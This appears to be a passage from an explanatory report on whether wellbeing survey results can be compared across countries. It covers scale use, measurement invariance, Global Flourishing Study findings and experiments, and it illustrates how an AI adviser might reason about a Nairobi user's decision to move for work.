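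The study covers only Britain, and most of the words people used had nothing to do with power or money. In *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*, Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026) used data from the Global Flourishing Study, which interviewed about 200,000 people in 22 countries. They correlated the ladder and the standard life satisfaction question with eleven other questions about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and money. Life satisfaction had the higher average correlation in every country, including Kenya (0.24 against 0.19). They expected the ladder to track the money questions more closely than life satisfaction did, but this was true in only 8 of the 22 countries. The survey introduced nearly all these questions with a ladder, so the image alone cannot explain the difference.

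Padgett and colleagues expect that the World Happiness Report's rankings would change considerably if it used life satisfaction instead of the ladder. Sweden does better on the ladder than on life satisfaction, while Indonesia and the Philippines score high on life satisfaction and on flourishing as a whole. A user choosing between countries could therefore get different advice depending on which of these two similar-looking questions the adviser used.

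### A model of what people report

A simple equation separates how people are doing from how they answer:

rating = a + b × w + e

Here w is a person's true wellbeing on a scale that would mean the same everywhere, and it can't be observed directly. The intercept a is a tendency to give high or low numbers regardless of how life is going. The slope b is how much the rating changes when w changes by one point, and e is random error.

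Arden and Belmar are two invented countries. In Arden, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, so people report their true wellbeing. In Belmar, people avoid extreme answers, which gives an intercept of 2 and a slope of 0.6. In both countries, people who stay in their home town have a true wellbeing of 7, and moving for work raises it to 8.

| | True wellbeing | Rating in Arden | Rating in Belmar |
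|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 7 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Moved | 8 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Gain from moving | 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Stayers are equally well off in Arden and Belmar, but those in Belmar report wellbeing 0.8 points lower. Even if the true wellbeing of Belmar's stayers were 7.5, they would report only 6.5 and still rank below Arden's. Comparing levels between countries therefore requires equal intercepts and slopes.

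Comparing the size of an effect requires only equal slopes. If Belmar had an intercept of −1 and a slope of 1, its people would report 6 and 7, and the gain from moving would match Arden's. A slope of 0.6 would lead a researcher to wrongly conclude that people in Belmar gain less from moving.

To rank the two options for people within Belmar, an adviser needs neither condition. Movers there report 6.8 and stayers 6.2, and any positive slope preserves that order, as long as movers and stayers use the scale in the same way. This is good news for the Nairobi user, because an adviser can compare Kenyans who moved with Kenyans who stayed without knowing how a Kenyan 7 relates to a Danish one. (It still has to deal with the other differences between people who move and people who don't.)

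*Measurement invariance* is the condition that a question relates to the thing measured in the same way in every group compared. Statisticians test for it with questionnaires that contain several questions on one subject, and distinguish three levels:

- **Configural invariance:** the same questions belong together in every group.
- **Metric invariance:** each question also has the same slope in every group, so researchers can compare the sizes of effects.
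- **Scalar invariance:** each question has the same intercept as well, so they can compare averages.

Oishi ran such tests on American and Chinese students' answers to the five statements in the life satisfaction questionnaire. "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing" was strongly related to overall satisfaction among the Americans but only weakly among the Chinese (0.38). In a stricter analysis that also tested how satisfied students had to be before they agreed with a statement, four of the five statements were biased. The least biased was "The conditions of my life are excellent." Adjusting for the biased statements reduced the American lead in satisfaction from 1.18 to 0.71 standard deviations, so about 40% of the original gap came from the questionnaire.

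These tests cannot check a question on its own, so they cannot check the ladder, which is a single question. They also compare the questions with one another, so they cannot detect modesty that lowers every answer by the same amount.

The Global Flourishing Study gives some reason for caution in comparing Kenya's ratings with other countries'. Gallup reviewed and pretested the study's translations, but *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples* (Zambelli, Tse and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average correlation among its 12 flourishing questions ranged from 0.67 in Hong Kong to about 0.22 in Egypt and Kenya. Kenyans may understand the questions less uniformly, or health, money and relationships may really be less closely connected in their lives.

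### When a move changes the scale

Ranking options within one country works only if the choice doesn't change how people use the scale, and emigration could easily change it. Suppose someone moves from Belmar to Arden and their true wellbeing rises from 6 to 7. If they keep using the scale as people in Belmar do, their rating rises from 5.6 to 6.2. If they start using it as people in Arden do, it rises from 5.6 to 7.0, more than twice the gain. Living among richer people may also raise their standards. If that lowers their intercept from 2 to 0.8 and leaves their slope unchanged, they will report 5.0, and the move will appear to have made their life worse even though it improved it.

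*Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation*, a forum post about aid programmes, gives a similar example with hypothetical figures. Recipients rate their lives 5 before the programme and 5.5 afterwards, but looking back, they say their earlier rating should have been 3. Their gain would then be 2.5 points instead of 0.5. The retrospective rating is not necessarily more accurate than the original.

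Following the same people over time solves only part of the problem. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones removes the effect of a fixed habit of giving high or low numbers. But when Benjamin and colleagues questioned people twice, typically seven weeks apart, only about 55% of the variation in intercepts persisted (slopes were steadier, at 89%). A randomised experiment also depends on the treatment not changing how people use the scale. And when people's ratings drift back toward their old level after a major event, a finding known as *adaptation*, they may have got used to their new life or may only have changed what they mean by a 7.

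### Anchoring vignettes

An *anchoring vignette* is a short description of an invented person, whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. Suppose people in Arden rate a vignette of a hard life 4 and one of a comfortable life 8, while people in Belmar rate them 4.4 and 6.8. Everyone has read the same descriptions, so the difference should come from how they use the scale. The 4-point gap in Arden is 2.4 points in Belmar, so converting Arden ratings to Belmar ratings takes a slope of 2.4 / 4 = 0.6 and an intercept of 4.4 − 0.6 × 4 = 2. Someone in Belmar who rates their own life 6.2 would be at (6.2 − 2) / 0.6 = 7 on Arden's scale. Researchers have mostly asked respondents to rate vignettes using a few verbal categories and adjusted the boundaries between them, but the reasoning is the same.

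This works only if respondents picture the same life when they read a vignette, and judge the person in it by the standards they apply to themselves. The economist Angus Deaton and others doubt that they do. Some respondents feel more sympathy than others, and they may fill in missing details from their own circumstances. Suppose people in Arden and Belmar use the scale identically, but respondents in Belmar assume that the people described have no pension and so rate them a point lower. The correction would then wrongly raise every Belmar respondent's own rating by a point.

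Oishi describes a European study in which Angelini and colleagues asked people to rate the life satisfaction of people described in short vignettes. One was John, a 63-year-old widower with little money and heart trouble, whose children and grandchildren visit regularly. More than 20% of Germans and Danes thought he was satisfied or very satisfied, compared with fewer than 10% of Italians. After the researchers adjusted for the vignette ratings, the difference in life satisfaction between Denmark and Italy disappeared. Danes and Italians may be equally satisfied and use the rating scale differently. Or Danes may value the family visits more, or assume that the welfare state looks after John, in which case the adjustment removed a real difference between the countries. The study used only two vignettes, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

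### Measuring scale use with circles

Benjamin and colleagues avoid some of these objections by asking about things unrelated to anyone's life. They put 18 *calibration questions* to 3,358 Americans recruited online. Some were vignettes, but others asked, for example, how dark a circle is, on a slider from 0 to 100. People who gave high numbers on the calibration questions also tended to rate their wellbeing highly, and those who spread their answers widely on one set did so on the other. The researchers used these answers to estimate an intercept and a slope for each person, which they call a "shifter" and a "stretcher".

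As a check, participants also rated their own height on the slider and gave it in feet and inches. If the two agreed perfectly, the standardised slope between them would be 1. The correction raised the slope from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight, so it evidently captures real differences in how people use scales.

The results were fairly reassuring for wellbeing research. The links between life satisfaction and income, marriage or unemployment hardly changed after the correction. Several of the same links with anxiety did change. This is because demographic groups used the scale similarly around 70, near the average for life satisfaction, but differently around 55, near the average for the anxiety question. The variance of wellbeing across people fell by more than half, mostly because the correction also removes random error.

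However, the circle questions can't capture all the differences in how people use scales, because only about three-fifths of the variation was general and the rest depended on the subject of the question. Researchers could capture more of it with vignettes about life satisfaction, but Deaton's objections would apply to those. The participants were also all in the United States. Caspar Kaiser, an economist who works on wellbeing measurement, asks in his 2026 comments on the paper whether the results hold across cultures and in low- and middle-income countries. Nobody can say how much to adjust ratings from Kenya and Denmark until people in both countries have answered calibration questions.

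### Feelings now and feelings remembered

In a 2002 study, Oishi compared people's daily ratings with their rating of the whole week. European Americans seemed to judge the week by their best day alone, while Asian Americans considered both their best and worst days. This would explain why the two groups' ratings differed when they looked back but not in the moment.

Scollon, Diener and colleagues (2004) found a different pattern in *Emotions across Cultures and Methods*. They gave about 400 students in the United States, Japan and India an alarm that sounded at random moments, five times a day for a week, and asked what they were feeling each time. Hispanic Americans reported pleasant feelings on 92% of occasions, European Americans and Indians on 83%, and Asian Americans and Japanese on 73%. So the groups already differed in the moment, and their order was broadly similar when they recalled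 the week.

Memory still distorted the students' reports. Across all groups, they reported pleasant feelings 81% of the time but later remembered feeling them 49% of the time. Their recall also depended on how they had described their emotions in general before the week began, even after the researchers controlled for what they had recorded during the week. The groups did not differ significantly in the unpleasant feelings they reported in the moment, but they did in their earlier general descriptions, where the Japanese students scored highest.

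Later studies mostly support Oishi's original result. In a 21-day diary study, European Americans reported higher life satisfaction than Japanese respondents but similar daily satisfaction. Koreans and Americans differed in life satisfaction but not in how they had felt the day before. Oishi concludes that cultures tend to differ less in momentary feelings than in overall judgments, because overall judgments leave more room for beliefs about how happy one is or ought to be.

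For comparisons between countries, reports of the moment or the previous day therefore look safer than life evaluations or memories of a longer period. Response styles can still affect these reports, since a Japanese student may choose a lower number for the same pleasure than a student elsewhere. The choice of which feelings to measure also matters, even setting aside which feelings people want to have. Among the Indian students, pride went together with unpleasant feelings, so an index that counted it as pleasant would mislead. Most of the evidence comes from students, and none of these studies included Africans. The advantages of momentary and previous-day reports matter less for a comparison within Kenya, and an adviser can reasonably use life satisfaction if the Nairobi user cares most about life as a whole.

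### Whether averages can rank groups at all

The model above assumes a linear relationship between wellbeing and ratings. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that without assumptions of this kind the data can almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. They stress that the problem remains even if everyone reports their feelings in the same way.

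Suppose half the movers in a survey rate their lives 4 and half rate them 9, while all the stayers answer 6. The movers average 6.5, which puts them ahead of the stayers. But the answers may be only ordinal, meaning that they show which lives are better but not by how much. If a 4 stands for 4 units of wellbeing, a 6 for 8 and a 9 for 10, the movers average 7 and the stayers 8. The stayers are then ahead, even though the order of the answers hasn't changed.

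A ranking survives every such rescaling only if, at any level of wellbeing one cares to pick, a smaller share of one group falls below it. Many surveys offer just three answers ("very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy"), which do not show how people are distributed within each category. Researchers usually fill the gap by assuming a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. But if two groups have different variances, their cumulative curves always cross somewhere, and a rescaling can exploit this. Suppose group A has the higher mean μ and the smaller variance σ². Replacing each person's happiness h with exp(c × h) produces a lognormal distribution with a mean of exp(cμ + c²σ²/2), and group B overtakes group A whenever

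c > 2(μ_A − μ_B) / (σ_B² − σ_A²)

If the means differ by 0.1 and the variances are 1 and 1.2, any c above 1 reverses the ranking. If group A has the larger variance, a similar formula with the signs changed also reverses the ranking.

Bond and Lang rejected the conditions for an assumption-free ranking in nine prominent areas of happiness research. One example, close to the Nairobi question, is Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped poor families move to better-off neighbourhoods. According to Bond and Lang, whether it made people happier depends on whether happiness is normally or lognormally distributed. The problem therefore also affects comparisons within one country.

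Defenders of happiness data accept the mathematics but doubt that anyone's feelings follow such a scale. In the example above, with c at 1, each step of one standard deviation would add about 2.7 times as much happiness as the step below it. *A Happy Probability* (2024), a reply to Bond and Lang, argues that researchers should ask how close the steps between ratings are to equal, because small differences may not matter in practice.

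Two kinds of evidence suggest that the steps on a survey scale are fairly close to equal. *Measuring the unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) reports an experiment in which people's use of survey scales departed only mildly from a straight line. Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) used surveys that followed large numbers of people in Germany, Britain and Australia for years. The lower people rated their satisfaction with a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave it later, and the relationship was close to linear. That would be an odd coincidence if the steps were very unequal. But it doesn't show that a 7 means the same in Kenya as in Germany, and people can act on a mistaken judgment, as the participants in Kahneman's cold-water experiment did.

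Kaiser and Lepinteur also re-estimated more than 30,000 results from over 80 economics papers to see how mild departures from a straight line would change them. The direction of an effect almost always stayed the same, but its statistical significance and its size relative to other effects often changed. If a survey finds that Kenyans who moved for work became more satisfied than similar people who stayed, an AI adviser can put some trust in the direction of that effect. It should be much more careful about telling the Nairobi user that living near family is worth twice as much as the pay rise.

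## Finding out whether the same things improve lives in different countries

An adviser can't apply German findings about job moves to a user in Nairobi without knowing whether the same things improve lives in both places. Researchers mainly use surveys and experiments to find out. Surveys that ask the same questions in many countries cover large parts of life, such as marriage and work, but are poor at showing what causes what. Experiments repeated in several countries give much better evidence about causes, but most have tested small things, such as buying a treat for a stranger.

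### One questionnaire in 22 countries

Researchers at Harvard and Baylor universities lead the Global Flourishing Study, a survey they run with the polling company Gallup. In the first wave, mostly during 2023, Gallup surveyed 202,898 adults in 22 countries across all six inhabited continents, and it plans to survey the same people every year for five years. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) published the first results in *The Global Flourishing Study*. Each national sample approximately represents the country's adults, but sample sizes range from 1,473 in Turkey to 38,312 in the United States, with 11,389 in Kenya.

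The study's main score is the average of 12 answers from 0 to 10, two for each of six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. The happiness pair includes the standard life satisfaction question. For character, people rate how true it is that they always act to promote good and that they can give up some happiness now for more later. The financial questions ask how often people worry about monthly expenses and about safety, food or housing, where 10 means never. *A cross-sectional analysis of male versus female flourishing among 202,898 participants* reports that character has the highest average across the whole sample (7.59) and financial security the lowest (5.8).

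The researchers chose the 22 countries, rather than selecting them at random, to cover as many people and cultures as they could where Gallup already had the means to do fieldwork. None is a low-income country, so the study has no evidence from places like Malawi or Ethiopia. Mainland China was missing from the first release because fieldwork ran late. Its 5,022 respondents were added in March 2025, which raised the study's coverage from about half of the world's population to about two-thirds. The original 22 countries are somewhat better off than the world as a whole, averaging 5.91 on the ladder question in Gallup's separate World Poll, compared with 5.60 for all 142 countries in the poll.

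### National scores

The World Poll covers far more countries in less depth, with about 1,000 people in each country every year. The World Happiness Report bases its ranking on the poll's ladder question, averaged over three years. In the newest edition, *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) ranks 147 countries, with Finland first and Afghanistan last. The table shows its figures beside the flourishing scores for seven of the countries in both surveys.

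| Country | Flourishing score (place among 22) | Gallup ladder (place among 147) |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.10 (1st) | 5.62 (87th) |
| Israel | 7.87 (2nd) | 7.19 (8th) |
| Egypt | 7.32 (7th) | 3.86 (139th) |
| Kenya | 7.28 (8th) | 4.67 (110th) |
| Sweden | 7.10 (13th) | 7.26 (5th) |
| United Kingdom | 6.79 (20th) | 6.69 (29th) |
| Japan | 5.89 (22nd) | 6.13 (61st) |

Kenya scores higher than Sweden on the flourishing index but far lower on the ladder, partly because the two measures include different things. Compared with the other countries, Kenya does best on purpose, self-rated mental health and volunteering, and worst on finances, employment, housing and life satisfaction. The flourishing index gives considerable weight to the first group, while the ladder seems to reflect more of the second.

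VanderWeele and colleagues warn against reading their list as a ranking, because translation, how people use response scales, the season, and whether interviews are by telephone or web may affect the averages. Japan also scores low on questions with only two answers, so they do not think a habit of choosing middling numbers is the only reason it comes last.

They also found that people in richer countries tend to report less meaning in their lives. An AI would be wrong to warn the Nairobi user, on this basis, that better pay will make life feel less meaningful. The pattern compares whole countries, which differ in religion, family size and much else, and it could hold even if every person who got a raise found life more meaningful afterwards.

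The World Happiness Report uses six factors to explain why ladder ratings differ between countries: income per head, having someone to count on, healthy life expectancy, freedom to make life choices, generosity and perceived corruption. It estimates how strongly each factor is associated with ladder ratings, then uses the same estimates for every country. This method can help explain why Finland scores above Kenya, but it can't show whether having someone to count on matters more to Kenyans than to Finns.

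In 2011, *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World*, by the psychologists Louis Tay and Ed Diener, addressed that question more directly. It used World Poll answers from about 61,000 people in 123 countries to check whether people had met six needs: food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. People who had met more of their needs reported higher wellbeing in every region. The most important need depended more on the measure of wellbeing than on the region. Life evaluation was most closely associated with food and shelter, and positive feelings with social support and respect. Each need also contributed largely independently of the others, which contradicts the popular idea that friendship matters little until people have enough to eat. For the Nairobi user, this suggests that more money and less company could have separate effects on different measures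 of wellbeing.

Needs are very general, however. Most people everywhere may need company, but they get it from marriage in one country and from brothers, neighbours or a congregation in another. People who ask for advice want to know about specific things such as marriage, rather than the general needs they meet.

### Which findings hold across countries

To compare countries, VanderWeele and colleagues estimated each association separately in every country and then averaged the results. They also calculated how widely the countries' true values spread around that average, a standard deviation usually written τ. If the values follow a bell curve, about 95% of countries lie within

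average ± 1.96 × τ

For people who were abused as children, the average difference in adult flourishing is −0.34 points and τ is 0.10, which gives a range from −0.54 to −0.14, all of it negative. For people whose parents divorced, the average is −0.07 and τ is 0.21, which gives a range from −0.48 to +0.34. Because that range includes both negative and positive differences, we can infer little about any particular country from the average.

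The table below sorts the main findings by how well they hold. Positive numbers mean the group named first scores higher. Except for childhood abuse, the averages are differences between groups with no adjustment for age or anything else.

| Comparison | Average | Range across countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar sign and size** | | |
| Abused as a child, compared with not | −0.34 | Negative in every country that asked |
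| **Same sign, very different size** | | |
| Employed, compared with unemployed | 0.69 | 1.50 in the United States, 0.09 in Kenya |
| Married, compared with divorced | 0.49 | 0.92 in Israel, 0.10 in Argentina |
| Attends services more than weekly, compared with never | 0.81 | 2.33 in Hong Kong, 0.15 in India |
| **Sign reverses** | | |
| Married, compared with single | 0.42 | Positive in most countries, −0.39 in India, −0.35 in Tanzania |
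| Women, compared with men | −0.07 | 0.26 in Japan, −0.39 in Brazil |
| 16 or more years of education, compared with 8 or fewer | 0.30 | Positive in most countries, reversed in Hong Kong and Australia |

The most stable findings concern harm in childhood. Feeling like an outsider in one's family is associated with lower flourishing (−0.26 on average) almost as consistently as abuse is. But advice can't change adults' own childhoods, and the findings about things adults choose are much less stable.

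Work is the clearest case. An adviser that learned from American data would expect an unemployed person to score 1.5 points lower than an employed one. In Kenya the gap is small and could be zero. The Nairobi user already has work and is considering better-paid work, so neither figure applies directly, but they suggest that American evidence about jobs may not apply well elsewhere. In many developing countries, self-employed people report higher flourishing than employees, which is another reason not to treat a formal job as the natural goal.

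Religious attendance has the largest average gap among the choices in the table, and the gap is most extreme in Hong Kong. *The Prevalence and Predictors of Experiences of Beauty in 22 Countries* shows the same contrast using another question from the study. In Hong Kong, 43% of people who never attend services report experiences of beauty, compared with 93% of those who go more than once a week. In Nigeria, attendance groups differ by at most one percentage point. Hong Kong's figures are somewhat suspect because respondents there gave unusually similar answers to all 12 flourishing questions. If some people give high numbers to everything, any difference between groups on the 12-question average will look larger.

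The results for age show why the average across countries can mislead. Averaged over all 22 countries, flourishing is flat at about 7.0 until age 50, then climbs to 7.4 among people over 80. But it rises with age in the United States, Sweden and Brazil, mostly falls in Poland and Tanzania, and is roughly U-shaped in Kenya, India, Egypt and Japan. A 29-year-old Kenyan may therefore be heading into a less happy period whatever they decide about the job, but one survey wave can't rule out the possibility that today's middle-aged Kenyans have always been less happy than their elders.

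The study compares immigrants with native-born residents, which is relevant to people thinking of emigrating. Immigrants score higher in Spain and Australia but lower in Mexico, India, Israel, Poland, the Philippines and Hong Kong. A Kenyan deciding whether to move to Spain needs a different comparison, between Kenyans who moved there and similar Kenyans who stayed in Kenya.

The link between social media use and wellbeing also varies by region. Helliwell and colleagues report that people use social media in similar ways around the world, but that heavy use is more strongly associated with lower life evaluations in English-speaking countries and Western Europe. Latin America has both heavy use and high youth wellbeing. Surveys there suggest that platforms designed for keeping up with people are associated with greater happiness, while platforms that serve content chosen by an algorithm are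 associated with less happiness at high rates of use.

These differences do not explain why young people's ratings of their lives have risen in some countries and fallen in others. Since 2006–2010, the ratings of people under 25 have risen in 85 of 136 countries but fallen by an average of 0.86 points in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Among 15-year-olds in 47 countries, the gap in life satisfaction between those who feel they belong at their school and those who don't is about six times the gap between light and heavy users of social media. An assistant that relies on British findings to tell a lonely teenager in Mexico to delete their social media accounts might take away one of their main sources of company.

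### Whether the domains rise together

Zambelli and colleagues also mapped the links between answers to the study's 12 questions. Each link is a *partial correlation*, which measures how strongly the answers to two questions are related among people who answered the other ten alike. Most links are positive, but their strength varies a great deal between countries, especially for the links among life satisfaction, happiness and mental health.

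Worry about monthly expenses has an average correlation of 0.18 with the other 11 questions in Kenya, compared with 0.37 in the United States. Nearly all the Kenyan correlations are about half as large as the American ones, so the gap is not specific to money, and noisier answers could account for all of it. The gap therefore doesn't show that money problems affect the rest of life less in Kenya.

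A decision can also improve one part of a person's life while harming another, even when the two are positively linked. People with secure finances tend to have good relationships, but the Nairobi user could still gain financial security in a way that damages their relationships.

### Why an association is not the effect of a choice

People who move for work can report higher life satisfaction than those who stay even if moving has no effect, because people who are already more satisfied may be more likely to move. Researchers call this *selection*. In an invented group of 1,000 Kenyans, half are outgoing and rate their lives 8, and half are withdrawn and rate them 6. Sixty per cent of the outgoing people move, but only 20% of the withdrawn ones. The movers are then 300 people at 8 and 100 at 6, averaging 7.5, and the stayers are 200 people at 8 and 400 at 6, averaging 6.7. This 0.8-point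 gap is larger than most of those in the table above, although moving did not change anyone's rating.

Selection may also explain some of the reversals. Single people are mostly young, and in Tanzania younger people report higher flourishing. Students, who are seldom married, score well above employees in both Tanzania and India. Age might therefore explain some or all of why married people score lower than single people in those two countries, and it would be rash to tell a Tanzanian that marriage will make their life worse. Testing the age explanation would require, at least, comparing married and single people of the same age.

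Wellbeing can also affect the things that seem to improve it. A cheerful person may find it easier to attract a partner or get hired, and someone in pain or deep depression may stop going to religious services. *A longitudinal outcome-wide assessment of the impact of happiness on flourishing* notes that most studies that follow people over time examine the causes of happiness, and few examine its effects.

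A third difficulty is that even when a link is causal, its strength can depend on local norms. Losing a job can mean shame as well as lost pay, and shame depends on what other people are doing. In *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), the economist Andrew Clark found signs of this in Britain, where unemployed people, particularly men, reported less distress if they lived in regions or households where more people were out of work. Something similar could explain Kenya's tiny gap, since being between jobs is common there. But many Kenyan jobs are also insecure and badly paid, which would shrink the gap by making employment worse. The difference matters for advice, because if bad jobs are the problem, a secure and well-paid one could help the Nairobi user a lot. Divorce may likewise hurt people more where relatives and neighbours disapprove.

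VanderWeele and colleagues call their comparisons between adult groups purely descriptive. They put more weight on their childhood analysis, in which adults recall their upbringing and the researchers adjust each factor for the others. They also calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain a result away. For abuse, it would need to be linked to both abuse and lower flourishing by a risk ratio of about 1.74, after adjusting for everything already measured. That is a moderately demanding requirement, but unhappy adults may also remember their childhoods as worse than they were.

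In its account of the study, Harvard University uses the childhood analysis to argue that religious attendance probably causes flourishing. The average result supports this, since adults who attended weekly at age 12 score 0.27 points higher than those who never went. The difference is 1.02 points in Poland but −0.22 in Kenya, where the margin of error includes zero. Kenyan adults who attend often report higher flourishing than those who never attend, but the childhood analysis, which comes closer to testing for a cause, shows no benefit there. An assistant therefore has good grounds for mentioning a congregation to a lonely person in Poland, but weaker grounds for promising someone in Kenya that it will help.

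### What a second interview adds

The study interviews the same people more than once, so researchers can check whether a circumstance at one interview predicts flourishing at the next. Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026) set out a common method in *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study*. Within each country, researchers adjust for up to 17 characteristics, including age, education, religion and childhood health. A stricter version also adjusts for how people were doing at the first interview, which removes much of the advantage of people who were already happy.

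*Longitudinal Analyses in the Global Flourishing Study* lists marriage, religious attendance, social support, a sense of belonging in one's country, hope and freedom to pursue what matters most among the prominent predictors of flourishing about a year later. It also lists loneliness, pain and health limitations. The strength of these associations varies considerably between countries, and the paper concludes that the best strategies will probably be tailored to each place.

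Someone who asks whether to marry needs to know about people who were single at one interview and married at a later one, compared with similar people who stayed single. Data on people who were already married at the first interview can't replace this comparison, because that group includes couples who have been married for 30 years and excludes everyone whose marriage had already failed.

The stricter adjustments also tend to shrink the results. In *Longitudinal associations of dispositional forgivingness with multidimensional well-being*, Cowden, Worthington and colleagues (2026) examined whether people who usually forgive those who hurt them do better on 56 outcomes a year later. In Nigeria, 8% of people say they rarely or never forgive, compared with 59% in Turkey. Forgiving people did somewhat better on many outcomes, mostly psychological ones, but most of the associations were very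 small, and adjusting for how people were doing at the start generally made them smaller. An assistant could reasonably mention forgiveness to someone who has fallen out with a sister, but it shouldn't expect this to change the person's life much overall.

*Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 62% of participants returned for the second interview. The figure was 68% in Kenya, 32% in Brazil and 24% in Hong Kong. By the third wave, the Hong Kong sample had fallen from 3,012 people to 390. Those who dropped out after the first wave were on average 41 years old, compared with 49 for those who stayed, and were more often single, unemployed and living in a large city. These are the people whose lives are most likely to be changing. A young Kenyan who moves to another city and gets a new phone number is harder to find again, so the study may lose some of the people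 whose experience the Nairobi user needs. Weighting can correct for differences in age or education, but it can't show how a move turned out for people who weren't interviewed again.

The time between interviews also varies, from an average of 240 days in mainland China to 566 in Australia. A benefit that fades within a year and a half will seem weaker in Australia, even if people in both countries react in the same way. Padgett, Felton and colleagues also caution that a difference between two countries' results may come from measurement error.

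### Cash in seven countries

Experiments avoid selection effects by assigning people to groups at random. Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn's *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness* (2022) reports one on money and happiness across rich and poor countries. The researchers used Twitter to recruit 300 people in Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. They randomly chose 200 to receive $10,000 each, provided by two wealthy donors, to spend within three months. The other 100 received nothing.

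Recipients were happier than the control group while they were spending the money, and still happier three months after the spending period ended. Happiness rose about three times as much in Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya as in the four richer countries. The benefit was detectable in households earning up to $123,000 a year.

The difference between countries need not have anything to do with culture. Suppose happiness rises with the logarithm of income everywhere, with the same slope b. A gift of $10,000 to a household with a yearly income of Y then adds

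b × ln((Y + 10,000) / Y)

This comes to 0.51b for a household on $15,000 and 0.15b for one on $60,000 (both invented incomes), so the poorer household gains about three times as much. Kenyans and Canadians could react to money in exactly the same way and still gain very different amounts from the same gift, because they start from different incomes. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, since it randomized who got the money but not who lived in which country.

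It also doesn't settle what smaller sums do. In another American experiment, Ania Jaroszewicz and colleagues gave more than 5,000 people in poverty either a single payment of $2,000 or $500, or no money. Recipients spent more for a few weeks, but they did not report better lives than the control group, and on some measures they reported worse ones. The researchers suspected that the money made people more aware of needs they still couldn't meet. Even within one country, someone who sees $10,000 as a windfall has a different experience from someone who sees $500 as a fraction of the rent they owe.

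A pay rise differs from both gifts because it continues and people have to work for it. For the Nairobi user, it also comes with a move. Dwyer and Dunn's results make it more believable that extra money improves lives in Kenya, but they don't show how spending evenings alone would affect the user.

### Generosity and gratitude

In *Prosocial Spending and Well-Being* (2013), Lara Aknin and colleagues tested whether people everywhere enjoy spending money on others. In World Poll data from 136 countries, people who had given to charity in the past month reported higher wellbeing in the large majority of countries, rich and poor. That could again be selection, so the researchers also ran experiments. About 800 people in Canada and Uganda, mostly students, recalled a time they had spent money either on themselves or on someone else. Those who recalled spending on someone else reported greater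 happiness in both countries.

In a further experiment, about 200 people in Canada and South Africa could buy a bag of treats, randomly assigned to be either for themselves or for a sick child in hospital whom they would never meet. In both countries, those buying for the child felt better than those buying for themselves, even though more than a fifth of the South Africans had lacked money for food at some point in the previous year.

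Most early experiments on generous spending were small, so in 2020 Aknin, Dunn and others repeated the main designs with many more people. Among 712 students who made a real purchase, those who bought for a stranger in need were again happier than those who bought for themselves. Among 1,950 adults who only recalled a purchase, there was no difference in happiness between the two kinds of spending. When 5,199 people did a revised version of the memory task, there was a small difference in favor of generous spending. The result from actual spending therefore seems fairly reliable, but the comparison between Canada and Uganda used the memory task and needs to be repeated. All these experiments measured how people felt within minutes. They can't show whether a person who sends a fifth of every salary to relatives is better off after ten years, especially if refusing would mean a family quarrel.

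Gratitude exercises, such as writing letters of thanks, help people more in some countries than in others. In 2013 Kristin Layous and colleagues assigned 250 Americans and 270 South Koreans to express gratitude, do acts of kindness or carry out a neutral task over six weeks. Kindness helped both groups about equally, but gratitude helped the South Koreans significantly less than the Americans. One possible reason is that thinking about a favour can also make people feel indebted, and that this feeling is stronger in South Korea.

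Later work has covered many more countries. In a 2025 meta-analysis, Hyewon Choi and colleagues combined 145 papers from 28 countries and found that gratitude exercises raise wellbeing by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, a small effect. Different teams ran the trials with different tasks and participants, so a difference between two countries may come from how the trials were run rather than how people there respond. The Big Joy Project, which Darwin Guevarra and colleagues reported in 2025, instead gave everyone the same week of short daily exercises, including gratitude and kindness. Nearly 18,000 people in 169 countries and territories took part, and their emotional wellbeing improved on average. But the project had no control group. People who sign up for a happiness programme may be having a bad week, and many of them would have felt better a week later anyway.

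Even trying to be happy seems to work differently in different countries. For *Culture Shapes Whether the Pursuit of Happiness Predicts Higher or Lower Well-Being* (2015), Brett Ford and colleagues asked people in the United States, Germany, Russia and East Asia how strongly they wanted to pursue happiness. Americans who wanted to pursue it more reported lower wellbeing, while their counterparts in Russia and East Asia reported higher wellbeing. In Germany there was no link. This was a survey, not an experiment, so unhappy Americans may simply be more eager to become happy. Ford and colleagues tested whether the results differed because people in Russia and East Asia more often pursue happiness through other people, by seeing friends or helping family, and found that this statistically accounted for the differences. If they are right, an American who calls a friend instead of working on their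 own mood should do about as well as a Russian who does the same.

### What an effect needs in order to transfer

Ford's explanation, like the example with logarithms, suggests that a country's name often stands in for something more specific. Statisticians call a characteristic that makes an effect larger or smaller an *effect modifier*. If researchers know how large the effect is at each value z of the modifier, they can predict the average effect in a new country from the share of people there at each value:

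average effect = Σ effect(z) × share(z)

Suppose moving to another city for work raises life satisfaction by 0.5 points for people whose parents can manage without them, and lowers it by 0.5 for people whose parents depend on them. In a country where 10% of movers have dependent parents, the average effect is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.4. In a country where 70% do, it is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.2. The averages have opposite signs, even though moving has the same effect on people in the same situation in both countries. An adviser that applied the first country's average to the second would be wrong about most people there. It would be right in both countries if it instead asked each user whether their parents depend on them.

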